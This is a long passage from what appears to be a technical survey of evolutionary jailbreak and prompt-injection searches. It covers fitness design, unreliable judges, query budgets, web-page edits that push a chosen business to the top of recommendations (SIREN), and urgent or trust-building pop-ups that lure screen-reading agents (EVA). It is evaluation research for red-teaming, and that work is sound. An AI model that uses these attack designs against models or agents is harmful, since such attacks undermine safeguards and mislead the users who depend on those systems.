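A weighted sum combines the aims into one number, such as the judge's score minus *w* times the length. If *w* is 0.002, A wins with 0.78. If it is 0.01, B wins with 0.50, and if it is 0.05, D wins. The choice of *w* can therefore decide the result, but the designer has to make it before seeing which trade-offs are possible. *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey, describes a system called Semantic Mirror Jailbreak that faces a similar trade-off between success and similarity to the original question.

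A hard constraint rejects any prompt that breaks a limit. With a limit of 30 words, A and C drop out and B wins. The rule is easy to apply, but it discards A even if a few cuts would have made it the best short prompt. Some searches build the constraint into how they generate candidates. Every suffix in the GECCO framework has 25 tokens, so the score doesn't include length. EvoTox similarly relies on a language model to reword prompts fluently and doesn't score fluency. When 81 readers compared prompts, they found EvoTox's clearly more fluent than handwritten jailbreaks, slightly more fluent than AutoDAN's and slightly less fluent than the original questions.

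A third approach is to keep every reasonable compromise. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. B dominates C because it scores higher and is shorter. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto set. A widely used algorithm called NSGA-II favours the Pareto set when it selects survivors. Among prompts of equal rank it prefers those in sparsely occupied regions, which it measures by the crowding distance

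*d* = Σ (*f*ₙₑₓₜ − *f*ₚᵣₑᵥ) / (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)

To calculate a prompt's crowding distance, the search takes the gap between its two neighbours' scores on each aim, divides it by the full range of scores on that aim, and adds up the results.

*BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies NSGA-II to jailbreaks with two objectives: the log-probability that a safety classifier assigns to the reply being unsafe, and the embedding similarity between the reply and the question. The second objective penalises harmful replies that drift off the subject. Wang and colleagues report that using both objectives matched or beat using harmfulness alone. They also list stealth as a goal, but both objectives score the reply, so the prompt's appearance depends on the edits, which swap sentences and synonyms.

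Other systems do score the input. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) mentions InstOptima, an earlier system that looks for a Pareto set over success, prompt length and perplexity. *OASIS* (2026) evolves sequences of text attacks, aiming for high success with little change to the text, and tests each sequence under a fixed budget and quality constraints.

Someone still has to choose between the aims once the search has produced a Pareto set. *OASIS* uses TOPSIS, a standard ranking formula, to pick one compromise at the end. The set can also contain useless extremes, such as a one-word prompt that never works, which would stay in the set because no prompt is shorter.

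### Compliant replies with nothing in them

Reply 3 in the tulip search would score well on its opening and pass a check for refusal phrases, but it gives no planting date. Real attacks produce the same problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) cites a finding from earlier work on StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning the model didn't refuse but its reply had little real content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) mentions a judge that counted replies as harmful when they consisted only of the markers for an unknown word or the end of a text.

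In the EvoTox experiments, AutoDAN got the fewest refusals, but its replies scored much lower for toxicity than EvoTox's. This may be another case of empty compliance, because AutoDAN maximises the probability of a compliant opening. However, Perspective measures offensive language, so politely worded dangerous instructions could also score low. The result shows that two fitness functions can rate the same replies differently, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which rating was more accurate.

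### Lucky scores

Because a target's replies vary, selection can favour prompts that were merely lucky. Some judges worsen this by giving the same reply different verdicts. Suppose a search tests 100 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. There is a 49% chance that at least one will succeed four or five times. That prompt will look at least four times as good as it is, and under elitism it may survive for many generations without being retested.

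ToxSearch is vulnerable to this problem because it tests each prompt only once. It also sets its threshold for elite prompts at 70% of the best score so far. A lucky score of 0.9 would therefore raise the threshold to 0.63, and prompts that had scored 0.6 more reliably would lose their elite status.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models to measure how much a judge's randomness can affect success rates. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, it fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers turned off the judge's randomness, so inconsistent verdicts had caused it. The exact size of the drops is uncertain because the researchers used only a small set of requests.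 A judge without randomness can also make the same mistake every time.

Even with a perfect judge, more tries produce more successes. If a prompt has a probability *p* of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Chouldechova and colleagues used this formula to re-examine an older comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, in which one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The attack with the 89% rate had 392 tries per request and needed only one to succeed, while the other was judged on a single reply. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance overall. They also sent each unaltered request 50 times to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, at a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. This is close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak, though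 the two studies used different judges.

### How false successes add up

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose that no prompt in a search ever works, but each test has an independent 2% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is:

- 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% in a search of 10 tests
- 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% in a search of 100 tests

If each search stops at its first apparent success, a study of many requests would report an attack success rate of about 87% with a budget of 100 tests and 18% with a budget of 10. The longer search would look far more effective, even though none of the successes in either search were real.

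Real errors are not independent. Prompts in a search often share an ancestor, so a judge that misjudges one reply may misjudge many similar ones. If mistakes cluster, fewer searches contain a false success, but the affected searches contain many. The error rate can also rise during the search, because a false success gets a high score, the search breeds from that prompt, and its offspring inherit whatever caused the error. The calculation leaves out this rise.

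A judge's error rate may also be higher than 2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a comparison of six judges with the majority verdict of three experts. One rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of harmless replies. At that rate, 93% of ten-test searches would contain a false success, if the errors were independent. Another judge missed 74% of jailbreaks. Missed successes lengthen a search and lower its reported success rate, whereas a false success can end the search with a prompt that doesn't work. The work recommends keeping false successes rare, even if this lowers every attack's success rate.

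### How reliable are the judges?

Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which was trained for this task, found 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models were right about as often or more often when they flagged a reply, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. The same replies would therefore produce very different success rates under different judges. The general-purpose models were small open models given a single untuned instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best judges available in 2026 perform.

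Gao also tested whether harmless additions could hide a harmful reply. Putting a one-sentence refusal in front of the reply reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' correct verdicts, but fewer than 1% of the classifier's. A gradient-based attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. These experiments show that superficial features can sway a judge, although they turned correct verdicts of "harmful" into "harmless", and a jailbreak search is rewarded for the opposite error.

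Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) studied false successes in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran several attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless replies, but its counts show that this is the harmful share.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One of them was the HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with people on 90% of Gao's sample.

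The two samples probably explain much of this difference. Gao used a set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate that classifier. Schwinn and colleagues included only replies that one judge had already labelled as successful attacks, which excludes obvious refusals and leaves many of the difficult cases. Their result does not mean that judges perform at chance on ordinary refusals. But their sample is relevant to the successes a search reports, because a judge has already labelled those as successful too.

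They also found signs that attacks exploit judges' mistakes. Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before the researchers corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards. In several attacks, people rated later replies no more harmful than earlier ones, so further optimisation had brought no clear gain.

Judges' errors can also distort comparisons between targets. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for a single test is

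TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Their advice is to measure the judge separately for each target and each attack.

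### Checking an apparent success

The remedy that needs the fewest extra tests is to repeat the test whenever a prompt appears to succeed. If false successes are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The chance of accepting a false success in a 100-test search then falls from 87% to about 4%, with roughly two extra tests. The repeat should use a new reply from the target, because a judge without randomness will return the same verdict on the old one. Repeating the test won't help much if the prompt keeps producing a kind of reply that the judge always misclassifies.

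Monteuuis and colleagues tried a stricter version in which a prompt had to pass ten times during the search to be accepted. When they later required ten harmful verdicts from the judge, these prompts had success rates 12 to 30 percentage points higher than prompts that had passed only once. But confirming a prompt this way takes many more tests, and it can reject good prompts. A prompt that works 90% of the time would pass all ten tests only 35% of the time.

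A second judge adds one model call per apparent success, and it should be different from the one that guided the search. The benefit depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, the false-success rate falls from 2% to 1% per test, and 63% of 100-test searches still contain at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues found that on some requests judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and concluded that a panel of judges was not enough. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes the search longer.

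Gao suggests correcting the final measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. With the HarmBench classifier's precision of 83.5%, a measured rate of 80% would become 67%. But precision depends on how often the attack works. A judge that recognises 97% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures has a precision of 98% when half of all replies are harmful, but only 33% when 1% are. A precision measured on one set of replies may therefore give the wrong correction for another.

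Human review is the most direct check on what a reply contains. Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to each rate half of a set of 60 replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6 and replies to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5, which confirms that the evolved prompts drew more toxic replies. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and they did not rate replies to competing attacks.

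Human reviewers can be fooled too. In Gao's study, two annotators checked 80 replies that had deceived a judge, and in two cases a refusal at the start misled one of them. Using more reviewers reduces such errors but multiplies the work. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, describes having four experts score each text independently as accurate but expensive and hard to scale. Best-of-N can try up to 10,000 versions of one request, too many to read by hand. A tester can instead have people check every apparent success, to catch false ones, and a random sample of the failures, to estimate how many real successes the judge missed.

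## How many rounds does the search need, and what sets the number?

The number of rounds a search needs depends mainly on how common successful inputs are near the seed and how well the fitness score guides the search towards them. If one rewording in five works, a tester will soon find one by guessing. Guessing is impractical if only one in a million works, so the search then needs a score that rises as it gets closer. Published counts also depend on when researchers stopped their searches and whether their averages include failed searches.

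### A hidden string of 20 bits

Theorists study these effects on the simple problem of finding a hidden string of zeros and ones. Finding a 20-bit string is like finding the one prompt that works among the 1,048,576 made by 20 yes-or-no choices of wording, such as whether to say "please".

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes the standard one-parent algorithm, the (1+1) EA. The algorithm starts with a random string of *n* bits. In each round it flips each bit with probability 1/*n* and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. Each round tests one string, so counting rounds is the same as counting tests.

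Suppose that the score is the number of correct bits and that *k* bits are still wrong. One way to improve is to flip a single wrong bit and leave all the others alone. The probability of this is

*k* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *k* / (*e*·*n*)

where *e* is about 2.718. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tries on average, so the next improvement takes at most *e*·*n*/*k* tests on average. Even if every bit starts out wrong, the expected total is at most

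*e*·*n* × (1/*n* + … + 1/2 + 1) = *e*·*n*·*H*(*n*)

where *H*(*n*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For 20 bits, *H*(*n*) is about 3.6, so the search needs at most 196 tests on average. Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, also give a more precise formula, which puts the average from a random start at about 130.

The search uses most of these tests to fix the last few bits. When ten bits are wrong, the next improvement takes at most 5.4 tests on average, but the last bit takes about 53. Starting from a seed with 15 of the 20 bits right therefore only lowers the bound from 196 tests to 124.

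Now suppose that every string except the right one scores 0, so the algorithm accepts every change and wanders at random. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites a proof that the search then takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ tests on average, or 1.66 million for 20 bits. Picking strings at random would take only 1.05 million. The one-parent search does worse mainly because more than a third of its mutations flip no bits and so repeat the previous test.

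A misleading score can make the search slower than no score at all. In a trap function, the score rises with each wrong bit, except that the correct string scores highest. The search therefore moves toward the string with every bit wrong, and can then reach the correct one only by flipping all 20 bits at once, which takes about 10²⁶ tests on average.

When prompts are scored by the probability that the target's reply opens compliantly, the score can reflect small improvements, much as a count of correct bits does. A success-or-failure score gives the search no direction until a prompt works, and a judge that rewards empty compliance can trap the search among prompts that get agreement without substance. The analogy with bit strings is loose because words affect one another's meaning, the target's replies vary, and many different prompts may succeed.

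That last difference can matter more than the score. If any string with at least 15 correct bits counts as a success, about one string in 48 qualifies. On average, random guessing then takes 48 tests, and the one-parent search with a point per correct bit takes at most 35 if it starts with ten bits right. The score saves a few tests here, compared with about a million when all 20 bits have to be right.

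### How a cap lowers the average

Most studies stop a search after a fixed number of rounds and report the average number of rounds for only the searches that succeeded. This average can be far below the number a search needs.

Suppose that every round has the same chance of success, *p*, regardless of what happened before. The true average is 1/*p* rounds. If the study stops each search after *B* rounds and leaves out the failures, the average it reports is

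1/*p* − *B*(1 − *p*)ᴮ / (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴮ)

With a cap of five rounds, the results are:

| Chance of success per round | True average | Share that succeed within 5 rounds | Average among those successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 rounds | 67% | 2.6 rounds |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 23% | 2.9 rounds |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 5% | 3.0 rounds |

The last target is 20 times as hard as the first, but the reported average rises by less than half a round. With a constant chance of success and a cap of five rounds, the reported average cannot exceed three, however hard the target is. A very low average, such as EVA's 1.18 to 1.71 iterations, therefore can't be interpreted without the cap and the failure rate.

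*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, whose prompt-writing model receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict before each revision. The experiments ran 30 separate lines of attack for up to three rounds each, so a search could use up to 90 queries. The influential early figure of twenty describes only successful searches and excludes the queries used in failed ones.

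The last column below includes those failures by dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes, assuming every failed search used its full 90.

| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, failures left out | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
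| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |

Claude Instant looks easier to attack than GPT-3.5 when the average leaves out failures, but it takes about 24 times as many queries per success when failures are included. Claude 2.1 has no reported average because PAIR never succeeded against it. All of these models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. PAIR needed far fewer queries than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which used about 256,000 per request, whether the true figure for Vicuna is 10 or 22.

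### Cumulative success curves

A cumulative success curve shows what share of all searches has succeeded by each round. Failed searches stay in the total, so a hard target produces a low curve, whereas an average over successful searches leaves the failures out. If the curve crosses 50%, the round where it does so is the median, which can be found without guessing how long the failed searches would have taken.

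Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, report such a curve for attacks on recommendations. In their set-up, a user asks a model for, say, the five best restaurants in a city, and the model answers from a set of web pages. An attacker who controls one of those pages wants a particular restaurant to come first. A language model edits the page, then revises it based on how the answer changed, for up to 20 rounds. Each trial allows only one type of edit.

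SIREN refines a single lineage. It attacks recommenders, so success means a changed ranking rather than a forbidden answer. Its curve is useful because it includes failures and covers two fairly recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Trials | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 124 | 9.7% | 32.3% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| 46 on Haiku 4.5, with all 23 types of edit | 13.0% | 39.1% | 47.8% | 60.9% |
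| 46 on Sonnet 5, with all 23 types of edit | 0% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 26.1% |
| 32 on both models, with 8 types chosen from earlier results | 18.8% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The successful trials took 5.48 rounds on average. Counting each failure as 20 rounds raises the average to 12.7, which is still too low because the failures might have needed many more. A study that stopped after one round would have found no successes against Sonnet in the 46 trials that covered every type of edit.

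Caville and colleagues collected a separate set of web pages for each model, so the curves for Haiku and Sonnet are not a controlled comparison. The 124 trials also covered only eight combinations of question and model, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. In the runs with all 23 types of edit, success rates ranged from 26% to 78% across these combinations.

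The curve rises more slowly than it would if every trial had a constant 9.7% chance of success per round. At that rate, 87% of trials would succeed by round 20. Among the trials that hadn't yet succeeded, the chance of success fell to about 7% per round in rounds 2 to 5, 3% in rounds 6 to 10, and 1.6% in rounds 11 to 20. Easy trials succeed early and drop out, leaving harder ones, so the rate can fall even if the search isn't getting worse.

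On Sonnet, by contrast, the chance of success per round rose from zero at the start to about 3% in rounds 6 to 10, then fell to about 1%. An editor learning from feedback would produce a rise like this, but it rests on 12 successes in total, so it could easily be random variation.

Some successes were also due to luck. Caville and colleagues replayed each of the 62 winning pages ten times in new sessions. The chosen business came first in 94% of the replays on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. If only repeatable successes counted, the Sonnet curve would be lower.

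Their cap of 20 rounds is a small example of how an average over successes alone can mislead. They cited PAIR's "twenty-query budget", but PAIR's actual budget was 90 queries.

### When the score stops rising

The SIREN curve tracks successes. A population search also has a fitness curve, which tracks the best score in each generation and can rise or stall before anything succeeds. Sun and Karafili examined both on three small open models in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 security conference CODASPY. They tested a genetic algorithm that kept ten prompts and an evolution strategy that chose two parents in each generation and used mutation without crossover.

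The fitness score depended mostly on how harmful a safety classifier rated the exchange, and partly on how closely the prompt matched the original request. A search ended when a reply contained no refusal phrase or after eight generations. Each generation had ten prompts, so a search that ran for all eight used at least 80 queries.

To choose the cap, Sun and Karafili ran both algorithms for 64 generations on one especially difficult request to Llama 2. Fitness rose early, then stayed flat for increasingly long periods. It remained near the bottom of a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. They concluded that later generations brought diminishing returns, so they set the cap at eight.

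The results varied widely between targets:

| Target | One direct request | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with system prompt | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, without system prompt | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, with system prompt | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |

Against the easier targets, many searches reached their best score in the first few generations, which Sun and Karafili attribute to strong starting prompts. Those prompts came from a known jailbreak template, so successful inputs were already common near the seed. Against Llama 2 with its system prompt, about 70% to 76% of searches ran to the cap without success, so an average over the successful ones would give almost no information about how many generations that target needs.

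The evidence for the cap is weak because it comes from one request's fitness curve, and that request may not be typical. Even when fitness stops rising, further generations could still succeed, because the classifier's score and the refusal check measure different things and a prompt could stop drawing refusals without gaining much fitness. A success rate at 16 or 32 generations, on even a small sample of the failed requests, would have been more informative. The refusal check also counts evasive or empty replies as successes, so the true success rates are probably lower.

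Sun and Karafili also compared their method with AutoDAN, whose score uses the target's token probabilities. On Vicuna, every method succeeded at least 98% of the time. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's two versions reached 38% and 61%, compared with 24% and 30% for the methods that used only the target's text output. This is weak evidence that a detailed score helps most when successes are rare, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. The paper also reports identical rates and running times for its own method here and in the main experiment, although the two were supposed to use different sets of requests.

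### Stagnation, restarts and mutation rates

A search has stagnated when its best score stops improving. It may have reached a point where every small change makes the prompt worse, or an improvement may be possible but unlikely to turn up in any one test. Both cases can produce the same flat scores. In the 20-bit search with one wrong bit left, there is a 15% chance of seeing no improvement in 100 tests, even though flipping that bit would complete the search.

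One response is to restart from a new seed or from the original one. If every round has the same chance of success, restarting makes no difference, because one run of 20 rounds is as good as four runs of five. Restarting helps when runs tend to get stuck, but it hurts when progress builds slowly, because it discards that progress.

PAIR works much like a search made of restarts, running many short lines of attack instead of a few long ones. Chao and colleagues chose this design because they found that each line was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. When they let a line run for more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the model writing the prompts got stuck in a loop.

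Restarting stalled trials might also help in SIREN, where the success rate falls, but the fall could come from hard trials that would fail even after a restart. To find out, a tester would have to restart half of the stalled trials, continue the other half, and give both groups the same number of extra rounds.

Another response is to make larger changes. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) shows that flipping each bit with probability 1/*n* is the best fixed rate for the one-parent search when every correct bit earns a point. But some problems require several changes at once. Suppose that the 20-bit search can only improve by flipping two particular bits together. The wait depends on the mutation rate:

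| Chance of flipping each bit | Average wait to flip one particular bit alone | Average wait to flip two particular bits together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 53 tests | 1,007 tests |
| 2 in 20 | 74 tests | 666 tests |

Doubling the mutation rate cuts the time for the difficult jump by a third but makes the ordinary step 40% slower. Doerr reaches the same general conclusion mathematically: large mutations mainly help the search escape dead ends and add little speed where small changes already bring steady improvement.

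An adaptive mutation rate is meant to give both benefits by making small changes while the score is rising and larger ones when it stalls. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version in a jailbreak search. Each part of a candidate starts with a 10% chance of changing. This rises by 10 percentage points after a generation without improvement, to a maximum of 30%, and falls by the same amount after an improvement, to a minimum of 10%.

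On one version of Gemini 2.5, this rule succeeded on every request and took 206 seconds on average. A fixed rate of 20% succeeded on 90% of requests and took 296 seconds, while a rate chosen at random in each generation succeeded on 88% and took 562 seconds.

These results favour the adaptive rule, but it is hard to see how it could have had such a large effect, because the search ran for at most three generations and the rate had very little time to adapt. A separate test on o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, is also puzzling. The full method succeeded on 90% of requests, compared with 80% when it was limited to one generation and 60% when it kept all the generations but the adaptive rate was turned off. The rule cannot adjust anything in a single generation, so one would expect the one-generation version to do at least as badly as the version without the adaptive rate. Random variation between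 runs could explain the difference, and repeated runs would help to settle it.

### The same number of unguided tries

Even without feedback, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries, so a rising success curve doesn't show that feedback is helping. Suppose an unaltered seed works 2% of the time and a random rewording works 5%. With 50 queries, resending the seed would succeed at least once in 64% of cases, and random rewordings would in 92%. A search with a 90% success rate after 50 queries would have done slightly worse than random rewording.

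Every claim of progress therefore needs the two controls suggested earlier, the unaltered seed and random changes to it, each with the same number of tries and the same judge as the search. If the search beats the unaltered seed but not random changes, varying the prompt helped but selection added nothing.

Best-of-N sampling, which dates from 2024, makes random changes to a request without building on earlier versions or using feedback from failed attempts. It is in effect a control for evolutionary search. If feedback helps an evolutionary search, the search should at least beat Best-of-N with the same number of queries.

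The studies above lack this control. Sun and Karafili compared searches of up to eight generations with a single direct request. Some of the searches' gain may come from making many more attempts, as happened when Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sent unaltered requests to Llama 2. Caville and colleagues did replay the unedited web pages 160 times, and the chosen business never came first. This rules out random changes in the ranking as the explanation for their result, but 20 independent edits without feedback might have worked as well as 20 successive ones. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the search as a whole and do not isolate the effect of feedback.

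Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five attacks, including AutoDAN, PAIR and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on four open models with 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack and sampled many replies to each prompt. If the attack was improving its prompt, later prompts should have succeeded more often than the first one when each got 50 tries.

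Only Greedy Coordinate Gradient and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently made prompts more effective. The other attacks had little effect on how well the prompt worked, so much of their apparent progress could come from making more attempts. AutoDAN improved little partly because its handwritten starting templates already worked very well on two of the four models.

Even when Greedy Coordinate Gradient improved its prompt, the gain came mainly from fewer refusals. Replies that were not refusals became no more likely to be highly harmful as the attack went on. In the tulip example, the chatbot would refuse less often, but its other replies would be no more likely to contain a planting date.

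Beyer and colleagues also found that one step of improving a prompt took the same compute as drawing 35 more replies with PAIR, and 322 more with AutoDAN. Shifting some compute from improving prompts to drawing replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. The trade-off is different for an outsider who pays only for queries to the target, because a step of PAIR sends the target just one prompt.

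The number of replies per request even changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one reply per request gave attack success rates of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, the rates were 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

In these experiments, the optimised suffix succeeded on requests where plain repetition had failed. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 replies to the unaltered request produced a success rate of 46%, and 1,000 replies raised it only to 65%. With a suffix from a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 50 replies reached 84%. But producing the suffix took 250 steps and as much computing as roughly 23,000 replies, so it remains unclear how well plain repetition would have done with the same resources.

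## Why did attacks on screen-reading agents appear within two rounds?

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. In *EVA*, Lu and colleagues attack these agents by adding a pop-up window to the page. Their search began with versions that rarely worked and needed an average of 1.18 to 1.71 rewrites, depending on the agent, to produce a pop-up that the agent accepted. The researchers infer that successful attacks form a dense region, so a search soon finds one. But the averages could also be low because a capable language model wrote each new version after reading the agent's reasoning, or because they leave out every search that failed.

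### Appearance or wording?

The first version of the paper, from 2025, described a different search. It kept a list of keywords, gave more weight to words from successful attacks, and used the list to write new attacks. This raised the success rate of pop-ups from 36% to 46% against GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, and from 14% to 30% against Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. Fake payment and email prompts succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on all six agents. The researchers attributed the successes largely to visual attention, because a centred pop-up seemed to focus the agent on a single button.

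Lu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the revision for Findings of ACL 2026, a publication of a major language-processing conference. In a pilot on 100 tasks, they kept the text of a pop-up fixed and tried three sizes, three horizontal positions and two text colours. Success rates ranged only from 13.3% to 19.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.3% to 40.0% on GPT-4V. On Qwen2.5-VL, red text in the middle of the screen did worse than black text in the same place. Evolving the wording raised success on that model to 68.4%, so they fixed the appearance and let the search change only the text.

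Differences of this size could arise by chance among 18 identical pop-ups, so the pilot provides no evidence that size, position or colour matters once a pop-up is easy to see. It is weaker evidence that wording matters more than appearance, because the researchers optimised the wording with feedback but tried a fixed grid of appearances without it. A fairer test would have compared 18 arrangements of one text with 18 texts in one arrangement. Every pop-up was also opaque and at least 300 pixels wide, so the result doesn't extend to faint or tiny text.

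A second pilot led the researchers to evolve pop-ups in two directions, trust and urgency. Of the successful attacks they examined, 96.6% fell into these two groups. But this figure leaves out failed attacks. If the two groups also made up 96.6% of all the attacks tried, they succeeded no more often than the others. The 2025 search could easily have produced mostly these kinds of attack, because its starting word list already leaned towards urgent and security-related terms.

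### How the search works

The search phase in *EVA*, called discovery, keeps a single pop-up at a time and has no population or crossover. As a harmless example, suppose an agent is looking up a garden shop's opening hours and the pop-up invites it to join a tulip newsletter.

1. The program adds the pop-up to the page, and the agent looks at a screenshot and chooses an action.
2. The program compares the position of the click with the positions of the confirm and close buttons. If the result is unclear, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and judges what it meant to do.
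3. If the agent accepted the newsletter, the search stops. If it closed the pop-up, the program records a dismissal. If it carried on looking for the opening hours, the program records neglect.
4. A language model rewrites the pop-up. After a dismissal it tries to make the text more credible, and after neglect it tries to make it more urgent. The program then returns to step 1, for up to five iterations.

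The diagnosis in step 3 gives the search more information than a success-or-failure score would, because it shows whether a failed pop-up needs to be more believable or harder to ignore.

The rewriting model also receives the user's task and the agent's reasoning. Someone who plants a pop-up in a web page would often see neither, so the search uses information that many real attackers wouldn't have.

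An attack can also count as a success in this search without causing a payment or loss of data. The judge in step 2 ignores whether the click landed accurately, so an agent that meant to press the confirm button but missed may still count. Agents that chose to deal with the pop-up before continuing count too.

The benchmark has 252 tasks, 63 each on saved copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. The researchers adapted the Amazon tasks from an existing benchmark, then made the others by substitution, so "add to cart" might become "star email". This makes the set closer to 63 patterns in four settings than to 252 independent tests. Two people checked that each task was clear and possible on the saved page. Because the pages are static, they can't show what would happen after the click.

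### Reusing the results

After the discovery phase, the researchers distilled the successful pop-ups into general rules, some for any website and some for each of the four sites. In the second phase, deployment, a program uses these rules to write a pop-up for a new task without further search on the target. This is a form of offline search, and it greatly reduces the work needed for each new attack.

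The paper's two main results come from different phases. The iteration counts describe discovery, while the success rates describe deployment. Averaged over the four sites, the success rates for the six agents were:

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered seeds | 4% to 26% |
| Pop-ups that a model wrote directly, without search | 34% to 55% |
| Pop-ups written from EVA's rules | 59% to 85% |

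EVA's lowest average is higher than direct generation's highest, so the rules seem to help. But much of the gain over the seeds comes from having a model write the pop-up in one attempt. The rules also include advice specific to the four test sites, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the rules would work on an unfamiliar site.

In one case, Gmail with GPT-4V, EVA succeeded on only 18.5% of tasks, below every baseline. It also trailed PopupAttack, an earlier method, on YouTube with GUI-Owl, a small model built to operate screens.

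The Gmail failure occurred even though successful searches against GPT-4V there took only 1.07 rewrites on average, tied for the lowest among all 24 combinations of agent and site. Finding some successful pop-ups quickly evidently did not mean that similar ones would work on most tasks.

### Do successful attacks form a dense region?

In a dense region, a large share of the possible texts would succeed. Estimating that share requires the number of failed attempts, but Lu and colleagues list only successful searches and don't report how many reached the cap of five. The column labeled as the total number of mutations equals the number of successes in every row, and the average number of rewrites leaves out the failures.

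The table below combines the published results for the four sites:

| Agent | Successful searches listed | Average rewrites | Range across sites | Successes through trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 123 | 1.18 | 1.08 to 1.41 | 86% |
| GPT-4V | 127 | 1.18 | 1.07 to 1.28 | 74% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 129 | 1.30 | 1.07 to 1.45 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 139 | 1.28 | 1.14 to 1.53 | 91% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 154 | 1.71 | 1.23 to 2.55 | 24% |
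| Qwen2-VL-7B | 178 | 1.66 | 1.61 to 1.74 | 20% |

These averages give each site equal weight. Weighting by the number of successes would raise GUI-Owl's average from 1.71 to 1.83, because its slowest site, YouTube, also had the most successes. YouTube's average of 2.55 is the only one above two.

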